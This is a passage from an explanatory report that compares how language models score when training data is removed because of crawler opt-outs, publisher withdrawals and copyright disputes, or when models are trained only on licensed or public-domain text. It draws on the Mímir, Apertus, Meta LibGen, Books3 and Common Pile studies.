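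The team sampled 12,800 *Times* articles and had the model DeepSeek-R1 write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in them. The model trained on all sites answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without the opted-out sites answered 27.5%. Guessing would give 25%. Chance could easily produce this difference of 14 questions in 1,000. At BLOOM's slope of 10 points for each tenfold change in documents, losing 31% of the documents would lower accuracy by 1.6 points, close to the 1.4 observed.

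The model trained without the opted-out sites also copied less. When the researchers had each model continue an article from its first 256 tokens, this model's longest match with the original was 8% shorter on average.

Larger models did far better on the same questions without seeing the articles. GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7%, though DeepSeek-R1 had written the questions. Some answers may be easy to guess from the wording. Even so, these models could lose much more accuracy than one that scores 29%.

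Republication would also give less protection after a lawsuit, because a robots.txt file covers only the site that publishes it, while copyright covers the text wherever it appears. A developer might then have to remove the blogs' copies of *Times* articles too, leaving fewer documents than in this experiment.

### Medical sites

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues also tried an estimate that needs less. They took a model that had trained only on the filtered collection, restored some of the opted-out sites for the last part of its training, and compared it with a copy that finished without them. They restored the sites for the last 10 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token run and the last 100 billion tokens of a 1.7-trillion-token run.

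Two of the tests concern medicine. PubMedQA asks about biomedical research papers, and Pinocchio's domain questions ask about public health and scientific claims.

| Sites restored | PubMedQA, short run | PubMedQA, long run | Domain questions, short run | Domain questions, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
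| Mathematics and science | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

In the long training run, restoring the medical sites raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points and the score on the domain questions by 2.4. Restoring the news sites, which should make little difference to either test, changed the scores by 0.2 points. In the short training run, restoring the medical sites did not improve the PubMedQA score and raised the score on the domain questions by only 0.6 points. A developer who tested only the short run could have concluded that losing medical publishers does no harm.

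An effect from the news sites was much harder to detect. The researchers restored about 10 billion tokens from nine medical sites, but only about 1 billion from ten news sites and 1.4 billion from six mathematics and science sites. They mixed in the restored pages in proportion to their share of the original collection, so the last 100 billion tokens of the long training run contained roughly 220 million tokens of restored medical text and 22 million of restored news. In that run, restoring the news sites raised the score on Pinocchio's questions about changing facts by 1.3 points but lowered the score on questions drawn from Reuters articles by half a point.

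Together the three groups total about 12 billion tokens, or 3% of what the filter removed. Removing all the medical material may therefore have lowered performance by more than two points. But text probably has an unusually strong influence near the end of training, in which case the same pages would have contributed less if the researchers had spread them over the whole run.

The medical result fits the prediction that losses are largest where a few publishers hold much of the writing on a subject.

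### The Apertus models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, including members of Fan's team, applied the same kind of filter to the training data of much larger models. They trained the Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. They checked the robots.txt files, again as of January 2025, of the million English-language sites and the million other sites that contributed the most text. If a site had opted out, they removed its pages from crawls going back to 2013. They kept sites whose files they couldn't retrieve.

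The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. Most of the losses outside English were in widely used European languages. This is somewhat reassuring for small languages, but these figures don't show how much any one of them lost.

The amount of data removed depended heavily on which crawlers were considered. The Apertus team removed a site if it blocked any crawler on their list. Of the English documents removed, 82% came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler, 44% from sites that blocked Anthropic's, and 18% from sites that blocked Meta's. A company that honoured only the blocks against its own crawler would therefore have removed fewer documents, and far fewer in Meta's case.

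The table compares Apertus with other models of similar size before post-training. MMLU is a set of exam questions in English, and INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

| Model | MMLU | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9 | 53.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 64.1 |
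| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.3 | 69.7 |

The smaller Apertus model nearly matched Llama on MMLU and beat all three comparison models on INCLUDE. The larger Apertus model scored well below Llama and Qwen on both benchmarks. On MMLU, it scored only 3.6 points higher than the smaller Apertus model, whereas the larger Llama scored 12.5 points higher than the smaller one.

The opt-outs are unlikely to be the main reason, because the researchers filtered the data for both model sizes in the same way. Larger models learn more from rare documents, so removing those documents may hurt them more. But the researchers suspect that they set the learning rate (the step size during training) too low for the 70-billion-parameter model.

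These comparisons can't measure a data compliance gap, because Apertus also differs from the other models in its architecture and mix of languages. Its developers used only permissively licensed code, filtered out the most toxic documents in several languages, and excluded about 2% of the tokens from the training objective to limit memorisation. Measuring the gap would take a second model that differed only in including the opted-out sites. No such model appears to exist, and training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model alone took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Apertus does show that developers can train a usable large model while honouring the opt-outs of January 2025.

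A newer version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre where the team trains its models. It can process images and audio and is better at reasoning, but EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) calls it an update, not an entirely new model, and mentions no new check for opt-outs. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus is closing the gap with its rivals but still has weaknesses on key tasks.

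As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Fan and colleagues' experiment, at its original size or larger. Materials for one are available on the project page of *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, which lists more than 487,000 English-language and 333,000 other domains that restrict AI crawlers and labels the FineWeb documents that come from them.

### How many sites have opted out since

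The small gap dates from January 2025, and opt-outs had been rising quickly before then. Fan and colleagues put the loss from three large web collections at 5% to 7% of tokens in April 2024. The share of opt-outs was higher among the sites that matter most for training. Open Future's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) summarises an audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which found that more than 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in the C4 collection had fully blocked crawlers, up from almost none a year earlier.

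Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, repeated the check on FineWeb-Edu itself. They sampled pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2024 and found that over 20% of the tokens came from sites that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8%. The sample covered only the million most visited websites, which block crawlers more often than others, and this would raise the figure. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted only blocks against Common Crawl, while Fan and colleagues counted blocks against any of 11 crawlers, and this would lower it. Some of the increase is therefore probably real.

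Some kinds of sites opt out more often than others. Of the news outlets that a media-rating site graded high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those it graded low. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's tokens that came from the highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the fall. By contrast, the share of FineWeb that passed FineWeb-Edu's filter for educational text rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

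The share of websites that have opted out is much lower than the share of tokens. Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 for *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). The share that had opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, with Slovakia, Hungary and Poland in between. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, and they tend to have the most text. The national rates are probably too low, because Lawenda took the site lists from Common Crawl, which leaves out many sites that block it. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of sites had opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

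The Czech rate is high mainly because the online shop platform Shoptet began adding a line against AI training to its customers' robots.txt files by default in August or September 2026. Without that default, the rate would be 0.84%. Shop pages probably contribute little to a collection of educational text. But if a company that hosts blogs or local newspapers made the same change, a developer could lose much of the writing in a small language within weeks, before most of the site owners had decided whether to allow AI training.

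The legal definition of an opt-out could matter even more than the trend. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that robots.txt files restricted 5% of C4, or 45% when they also counted websites' terms of service. Under the Hamburg ruling that an opt-out has to be machine-readable, many of those terms would have no effect. If a court accepted opt-outs written in ordinary prose, the removed set would be several times larger.

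At the illustrative slope of 15, removing 8% of the documents about each fact lowers the score by 0.5 points, removing 20% lowers it by 1.5, and removing 45% lowers it by 3.9. These estimates assume that sites which republish or summarise the removed pages stay open to crawlers at the same rate as other sites. If blogs and news aggregators also start blocking crawlers, the facts that survived in Fan and colleagues' experiment will start to disappear along with their original sources.

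## Experiments with copyrighted books and newspapers

Removing news publishers from the training data barely hurt the performance of Fan and colleagues' small English models, probably because other websites had copied much of the news. Norwegian has far fewer web pages that could replace removed text. When researchers in Norway measured what publishers' material adds to a model, newspapers brought one of the largest gains and novels slightly lowered the overall score. Their experiments mostly added text instead of removing it, so the gains may not equal the losses from removing the same text.

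### The Mímir project

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked their government for compensation if developers used their material to train language models. The Ministry of Culture and Equality instructed the National Library to produce evidence for a payment scheme. The library, which has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country, set up the Mímir project with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The rights-holders agreed to the experiment.

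De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) assembled two collections of text for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. The base collection has 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code, government reports, older books and some newspapers. The extended collection has 82 billion words, including 18 billion from publishers' books and 9 billion from their newspapers.

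The team trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each, which took 270,000 hours of processor time. Two began from random weights, one on each collection. Two more had a warm start, meaning that training began from the weights of an existing model, Mistral 7B. The team made another nine by training the base model for 10,000 more steps, each on one selection of the publishers' material, such as fiction or newspapers. The last four are versions of the first four that the team also trained to follow instructions.

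All the models were tested on 28 tasks covering nine skills. Each skill has a score from 0 to 100, and the total is the sum of the nine scores.

| Publishers' material added to base | Words (billions) | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 0 | 414.0 | |
| Everything, trained from scratch (extended) | 27.2 | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Nonfiction and newspapers | 20.3 | 441.0 | +6.5% |
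| Newspapers | 9.0 | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | 436.8 | +5.5% |
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Books first written in Norwegian | 13.4 | 427.9 | +3.4% |
| Nonfiction | 12.4 | 427.4 | +3.2% |
| All books | 18.1 | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | 408.2 | −1.4% |

The extended model scored 6.73% higher than the base model, and extra training on newspapers alone raised the score by 6.37%. Adding fiction lowered the total score by 1.40%. The detailed scores also show a drop for translated books, many of which are probably novels, although the researchers call fiction the only harmful addition.

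### Gains and losses by skill

The totals conceal large differences between skills.

| Skill | Base | Extended | Newspapers added | Nonfiction added | Fiction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 69.5 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 33.7 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
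| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 41.4 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 47.6 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 41.2 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 41.0 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 40.2 | 52.9 | 38.9 | 37.3 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.3 |

Over 90% of the extended model's advantage comes from sentiment, Norwegian language and summarisation. With newspapers, Norwegian language and translation improved by a combined 31 points, while the other seven skills lost about five points in total. The Norwegian language tests cover comma placement, grammar correction and idioms, so professionally edited text should help.

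Training on fiction made the model's writing more varied and raised its commonsense score by a point and a half. None of the tasks involves writing a story or explaining a plot, and de la Rosa and colleagues want new tests that do. Until such tests exist, the 1.40% drop is weak evidence that a developer could remove novels from its training data without harming the model.

World knowledge barely changed when the researchers added 12 billion words of nonfiction, which is surprising if accuracy depends on how many documents state a fact. But the extra training stage was short, and its learning rate started at a tenth of the original. The books may also have been largely unrelated to the quiz questions.

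### Other differences between the models

The extended collection has 42 billion more words than the base collection, and publishers supplied only 27 billion of them. The researchers kept the proportions of languages fixed, so when they added Norwegian books they also added more foreign-language text and code. The Wikipedia text grew from 1.0 to 2.8 billion words and the code from 3.4 to 7.1 billion. Some of the extended model's advantage, particularly in world knowledge, may come from this added material, which a developer could keep after losing the publishers' works.

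The extra repetition in the base model's training probably mattered little. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the base model went through its collection about three times and the extended model about twice. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, three passes over the same text are as useful as one pass over 2.9 times as much new text.

The nine models with extra training have a more serious problem. They trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model, an increase of 16%, and the paper lists no control model that spent those steps on more of the base collection. Readers therefore can't separate the effect of the books from the effect of the additional training. All nine models improved on sentiment, Norwegian language and variation, and got worse at reading comprehension and summarisation, whether they trained on novels or newspapers. The additional training itself may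 well have caused part of these changes.

Comparisons among the nine models are fairer because they all had the same number of extra training steps. The newspaper model scored 32 points higher than the fiction model, and no missing control can explain that gap. However, the models repeated their material to different degrees. In 10,000 steps, the fiction model went through its books about four times, while the model with all books and newspapers went through its material about once at most. Each model was also trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

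Test reviews appearing in the newspapers are unlikely to be the main reason the sentiment scores rose, because books alone raised the score by 6.7 points, almost as much as newspapers did. The newspapers could still have contained some test reviews, since the tests use professional reviews and newspapers publish them.

### Warm starts and instruction training

With a warm start, the model trained on the base collection scored 480.3 and the one trained on the extended collection scored 483.0. The extended collection's advantage shrank from 28 points to 2.7, and the model trained on the base collection did better on world knowledge.

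The researchers give two possible reasons. The first is that Mistral had already been trained extensively, so more text of any kind would have added less. The second is that Mistral's training data, which its developer has not disclosed, may have included similar books and articles. If the second reason is right, the warm base model had already learned from the disputed kind of material, and its small loss is weak evidence about the effect of removal. A developer that has to remove a set of books also could not simply build on another company's weights, unless it knew that those weights were produced without those books. The researchers regret not starting from a model with documented training data, such as OLMo.

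Training on instructions also narrowed the gap between the two models trained from scratch, from 28 points to 13. The training consisted of four passes over nearly 5,000 examples that research assistants had written or annotated, covering reading comprehension, Norwegian culture and the meaning of words.

The gap narrowed on some tasks and widened on others. It fell from 9.4 points to 2.9 on Norwegian language and from 8.6 to 1.3 on summarisation, but grew slightly on world knowledge, from 2.3 to 3.1, and on sentiment, from 7.6 to 9.5. A few thousand examples evidently taught the base model to produce the kind of answer some tasks require, but not the facts it lacked.

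This also makes the newspapers' results look less impressive. The instruction examples had no translation category, yet they raised the base model's translation score from 41.6 to 58.8, a larger gain than newspapers had produced. They also raised its Norwegian language score from 38.3 to 53.5. Much of the apparent benefit of newspapers may therefore have come from the model learning to answer in the expected form, which a developer can easily restore in post-training. An auditor should compare finished assistants as well as pretrained models, because post-training may reverse a loss caused by the removal before users see it.

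### Newspapers withdrawn during the project

The project also had to remove some of its own data. The team had intended to release the base collection and the models trained on it, because existing agreements covered all the material. After seeing the results, some rights-holders demanded that those agreements be reinterpreted, particularly the terms that let others use newspapers for language technology.

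The researchers removed the affected newspapers, about a billion words, and trained two new models on the rest, one from scratch and one starting from Mistral's weights. They released both under a permissive licence. They report that the new models performed "on par" with the ones they replaced, but the paper includes no scores for the new models.

This matches the situation an audit has to assess unusually closely, since the owners withdrew permission and the developer trained again. It is also a mild case, because a billion words is only 2.5% of the base collection. At the illustrative slope of 15, losing 2.5% of the documents about each fact lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 points, which could hardly have shown up in the results of the 28 tasks.

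The same billion words made up nearly a third of the collection's newspapers. If a town's local paper was withdrawn, the town could have lost most of its coverage, and the model might have become much worse at answering questions about it. The study reports no test of this, so the "on par" result is good evidence about the models' general ability in Norwegian but very weak evidence about their knowledge of local facts.

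### Meta's tests of pirated books

Fiction did better in experiments that Meta ran on its Llama models. The experiments became public through *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued the company for copyright infringement. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta downloaded the pirate library LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether its books were worth training on. It planned to license those or similar works if they were, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Negotiations with publishers went badly, and in spring 2023 Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. The *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) puts the 2022 download from LibGen's fiction section at over two million works.

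Meta's tests were ablations, experiments that compare models trained with and without one component. Business Insider's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025) reports that the company replaced part of its training data with LibGen books and retrained Llama. The score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 4.5% when the books included science, technology and fiction, and by 6% when they were only fiction. Gains on Social IQA (SIQA) were as high as 5.5%.

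Nick Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, told Business Insider that the BoolQ result shows how much specific training data can matter. His example is a question about whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*, which he thinks a model can answer with certainty only if it was trained on Tolkien's books. But BoolQ supplies a short passage with each question, so the gain may come from better reading comprehension rather than better knowledge of the novels. Removing Tolkien's books would also probably have less effect than removing most other authors' books, because fans have described his world on many websites.

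The article doesn't give the size of the models, the share of the data that Meta replaced or the number of training runs. It is also unclear whether the percentages are percentage points or relative gains. The article names only two benchmarks, so a reader cannot tell whether the books made the model worse at other tasks.

Meta's results conflict with Mímir's less than they seem to. SIQA tests reasoning about why people behave as they do, which novels describe at length, and fiction also improved commonsense reasoning in the Norwegian tests. The reading results are harder to reconcile. Fiction lowered Mímir's reading score by over four points, but so did several other additions, and the cause is unclear because the control is missing.

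Neither experiment tested how well a model works with long texts, the ability that Meta's witnesses emphasised. One expert described books as "long but consistent", and the court accepted that this makes them especially good for teaching that ability. The Mímir models could process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so they were never trained on more than a few pages of a book at once, and the questions in BoolQ and SIQA are short. Removing books could make a model worse at handling long contracts or long conversations, and tests like these would not detect it.

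The lawsuit has not forced Meta to find out what its models would lose without the books. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim, but stressed that the authors suing Meta had made the wrong arguments. He also noted that they had not sought a preliminary injunction requiring retraining. According to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, the part of the case still open in April 2026 was about whether Meta had distributed the books while downloading them, and a hearing was due in February 2027.

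### Knowledge of particular books

A model's general scores may stay the same even if it loses knowledge of individual books. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) estimated how much commercial models' knowledge of a book depends on Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that Shawn Presser assembled for training language models.

They tested six models on 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. From each book they took up to 100 short passages that contained exactly one name, hid the name and asked each model to supply it. One passage from *The Lightning Thief* describes someone who pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the right answer is Grover. The passages don't identify the book, and people score 0% on similar tests.

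A simple comparison would be misleading, because the books in Books3 may be better known than the others. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used each book's year of publication to predict how likely it was to be in Books3, then checked whether models did better on books from years with a high likelihood. Books3 has many books from 2011 to 2014 and few from after 2018, apparently because the pirate site behind it was most active in certain periods. Economists call a factor used in this way, here the publication year, an instrumental variable. The method gives the effect of Books3 only if the year has no other influence on the scores.

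| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Estimated effect of Books3 (points) | Effect relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 2.8 | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 2.3 | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 1.3 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 1.1 | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14 | 1.0 | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.1 | indistinguishable from zero |

The effect was larger for books with few Goodreads reviews, as redundancy would predict. *Memorization* (2025) reports that researchers could extract more text from a model for popular books, probably because the training data contains more copies of them. For books with over 1,000 reviews, Jia and Nagaraj's estimates were negative, which they call puzzling. Redundancy does not explain why having the full text would make a model worse at recalling names from it, so the result may reflect a fault in the method.

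The legal scholar Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, calls the gains of 21% to 23% an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. His complaint about the definition is clearly fair. In absolute terms, the largest effect is fewer than three names per hundred passages, and Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that the test is narrow.

The instrument is also open to doubt. The researchers see no reason other than Books3 why a book from 2018 should differ from one from 2022. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, before the later book came out. Recent books have also had less time to collect reviews, quotations and fan pages. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the number of reviews and ratings, which partly addresses this objection but leaves the problem of training dates.

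The comparison group is also a problem. The researchers needed the full text of every book, including those outside Books3, and got it from LibGen, a pirate library that AI companies used. Meta had trained on LibGen before it released Llama 3.1, so for that model the study may have compared books that appeared twice in the training data with books that appeared once. That would make the effect of Books3 look too small. These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, so the true effect of training on a book could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

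Even a precise estimate would cover only part of the loss, because the test compares different books within the same model, and any general skill the model acquired from Books3 would help it equally with both groups. It is also unclear whether forgetting names counts as a regression. A reader who asks about a minor character would notice the loss, but the novelist who sued may see it as the purpose of the removal.

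### Adding data and removing it

When two models are both trained from scratch, the gain from adding data equals the loss from removing it. If the extended Mímir model scores 28 points more than the base model, a developer that went back to the base collection should expect to lose about 28 points. Most of the experiments with books and newspapers did not compare two models trained from scratch.

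Write v(S) for the score of a model trained on collection S, B for the base collection, A for the material in dispute and C for everything else the developer has. Then

gain from adding A = v(B + A) − v(B)

loss from removing A = v(B + C + A) − v(B + C)

The two are equal if C neither duplicates A nor changes how much the model learns from it. The Mímir scores suggest that they can differ widely. Adding newspapers to the base model raised the total by 26.4 points, but the model with both books and newspapers scored only 8.3 points more than the one with books alone. So if a developer still has the books, losing the newspapers lowers the score by only about a third of those 26.4 points. Adding books to the base model raised its score by 13.3 points, yet the model with both scored 4.7 points less than the one with newspapers alone.

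Some of this comes from the fixed number of steps, since a model that trains on both kinds of text spends fewer steps on each. These figures are also a problem for the ministry's payment scheme. The separate gains sum to 39.7 points, but training on both kinds of text produced a gain of only 21.7, so paying each group for its separate gain would mean paying for nearly twice the benefit.

The results also depend on timing, because the nine additions came at the end of training, when new text can displace what a model learned earlier. Mistral 7B scored 58.9 on world knowledge before the team trained it on Norwegian material and between 51 and 54 afterwards. A late addition can therefore lower a score even if the same text would have been harmless, or useful, in a full training run. Removing fiction from the start would not necessarily reverse the 1.40% drop.

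The developer also has to decide what replaces the removed set. Meta's tests are more relevant to this decision than Mímir's late additions, because Meta's books displaced other text. If the same mix of other text replaced the books, the model should lose roughly what it had gained from them. It might lose much less if the developer bought licensed books instead.

A direct test would train one model on everything and another on everything except A, much as Shayne Longpre and colleagues did in 2023 when they removed whole domains of text. Researchers seldom do this, largely because it takes so much computing time. Each of the Mímir models trained from random weights took about 50,000 hours of processor time, while each late addition took between 4,800 and 9,100.

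## Models trained only on licensed or public-domain material

When a publisher withdraws its material, a developer still has most of its training data. Some research groups have excluded far more by building licensed-only models, which learn almost entirely from openly licensed and public-domain text. Giving up nearly the whole web does little harm to their performance on exam questions and programming, but they do clearly worse on questions about everyday activities.

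### Why these models are weaker evidence than ablations

As with Apertus, a licensed-only model usually differs from its comparison model in more than its data. The two often come from different years, and the later team knows more about filtering text and setting up a training run, which can hide a loss caused by restricting the data. The models may also differ in how much training they received and which instruction examples their teams added.

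The training data for these models also excludes far more than any court or publisher has yet required, including other unlicensed pages that would repeat a withdrawn newspaper's facts. All else being equal, these models should lose more than a model would from an ordinary legal removal.

### The Common Pile and Comma

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, computer code and Wikipedia. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, which rules out the many websites that forbid commercial use.

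The web supplied very little openly licensed text. The team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with a suitable Creative Commons notice, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice may cover only one photograph on a page. After further filtering, 58 gigabytes remained, or about 15 billion tokens.

Cleaning shrank the collection to 1.8 terabytes, mainly because the team discarded most of the code. They then adjusted how often each source appeared in training. Research papers made up 34% of the final mix, Stack Exchange and source code 13% each, licensed web pages and Wikimedia sites 9% each, and news articles 0.04%.

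The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on this mix: Comma v0.1-1T, on one trillion tokens, and Comma v0.1-2T, on two trillion. They compared these with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar amounts of training. The programming scores are the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of ten attempts.

| Test | Subject | Comma 1T | Llama 1 | Difference | Comma 2T | Llama 2 | Difference |
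|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 52.8 | 44.5 | +8.3 | 45.8 | 48.5 | −2.7 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 68.4 | 67.9 | +0.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | +2.3 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 42.4 | 34.8 | +7.6 | 49.8 | 45.8 | +4.0 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 75.7 | 75.4 | +0.3 | 78.6 | 80.2 | −1.6 |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 62.6 | 76.2 | −13.6 | 64.4 | 76.2 | −11.8 |
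| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 47.0 | 51.2 | −4.2 | 46.2 | 48.4 | −2.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday concepts | 59.4 | 61.8 | −2.4 | 64.0 | 62.8 | +1.2 |
| PIQA | Practical physical tasks | 70.8 | 77.2 | −6.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | −4.2 |
| Social IQA | Motives and reactions | 50.8 | 50.3 | +0.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | +1.5 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 36.5 | 19.9 | +16.6 | 44.2 | 26.1 | +18.1 |
| MBPP | Short programs | 35.5 | 27.9 | +7.6 | 41.5 | 28.5 | +13.0 |
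| Average | | 54.7 | 53.4 | +1.3 | 57.4 | 55.8 | +1.6 |

Comma has the higher average in both comparisons, but only because of its programming scores. On the other nine tests, Comma 1T averages 58.9 to Llama 1's 59.9, and Comma 2T averages 60.6 to Llama 2's 62.1.

Comma's lead over Llama 1 in programming probably has little to do with licences. Code made up 4.5% of Llama 1's training mix, according to Meta's 2023 paper, which is about a third of its share in Comma's. Comma's training data also included a great deal of technical discussion. A developer using unlicensed data could have chosen the same proportions.

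Some of the other differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. Kandpal and colleagues repeated the one-trillion-token run with a larger batch size, and again with the data in a different order. Across the three runs, ARC-Challenge scores ranged from 45.2 to 50.8, so Comma's lead over Llama 1 on that test may be due to chance. HellaSwag scores stayed between 60.8 and 62.9 and PIQA scores between 70.4 and 71.0, so Comma's losses on those two tests are far too large to be due to chance.

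In the run with reordered data, the model trained mostly on patents for the first third. Its average was 53.5, compared with 53.6 for the main run before the team averaged several saved versions of the weights as a final step.

The researchers report that Comma 1T beat other models with the same budget on more than half of the tests. It beat the models in their main chart on six of eleven tests, but StableLM, whose results are in the appendix, scored higher on MMLU. Including StableLM lowers the count to five of eleven.

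Repetition limited the benefit of the longer run. Comma 2T was trained on the same mix twice, which meant about twelve passes over many sources and as many as sixteen over a few. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, six passes are equivalent to about 5.3 passes of fresh text, and twelve to about 8.8. The second trillion tokens were therefore worth roughly 60% as much as new text. Kandpal and colleagues think a mix designed for two trillion tokens would have done better.

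The comparison also included Qwen3 8B, which its developer trained on 36 trillion tokens. It scored 77.0 on MMLU and solved 94.5% of the HumanEval problems, far above Comma on both. On HellaSwag it scored 77.0, less than a point above Llama 1. More training on the same licensed text is therefore unlikely to eliminate Comma's deficit on that test by itself.

### Collections compared under equal training

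The same team ran a second comparison that avoids most of the problems with the first. They took several collections and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each, with the same architecture and settings. The "exercises" in the table are sets of example questions and answers that the Common Pile includes.

| Collection | HellaSwag | PIQA | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | Social IQA | ARC | MMLU | Average |
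|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 29.9 | 58.2 | 28.4 | 26.8 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 26.3 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 33.1 | 27.5 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 33.6 | 61.0 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 37.7 | 34.2 | 27.0 | 35.7 |
| Comma's mix | 39.9 | 65.8 | 32.4 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.2 |
| Comma's mix without exercises | 37.6 | 63.8 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 38.5 |
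| The Pile (unlicensed) | 35.8 | 66.8 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 27.8 | 38.0 |
| OSCAR (unlicensed) | 40.8 | 69.7 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 39.7 | 35.4 | 27.6 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb (unlicensed) | 48.2 | 73.4 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 38.0 | 29.1 | 42.4 |

These averages cover the seven tests shown. The paper's own averages are one to two points higher, apparently because they still include Winogrande. The team dropped that test because Comma's exercises contain Winogrande's training questions.

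FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, came first on five of the seven tests and tied with Comma's mix on ARC. Comma's mix was 0.4 points ahead on MMLU, where every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. It trailed FineWeb most on HellaSwag, by 8.3 points, and PIQA, by 7.6, the same two tests where the full-size Comma models trailed Llama most. Because the training was identical, neither the age of the comparison model nor its budget can explain these gaps.

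This comparison is the best evidence that licensed text itself lacks something. But it compares whole collections, which also differ in quality filtering, subject and amount of code, and none of the seven tests measures coding ability.

The model trained on KL3M had the lowest average score. KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents, because its builders reject the share-alike licence that Wikipedia and Stack Exchange use. On HellaSwag, the model scored 29.9, about five points above random guessing. A stricter reading of the licences can therefore lower scores by several more points, although these tests don't cover the legal and administrative work that KL3M's documents should be useful for.

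### Common Corpus and the Pleias models

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens, assembled in a project led by the French company Pleias. It covers many languages, at least nine of which have 10 billion tokens or more. Most of the text is in the public domain, and much of it comes from digitised newspapers, books and official documents. The researchers compared the collection with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb and found that under 2% of pages overlapped.

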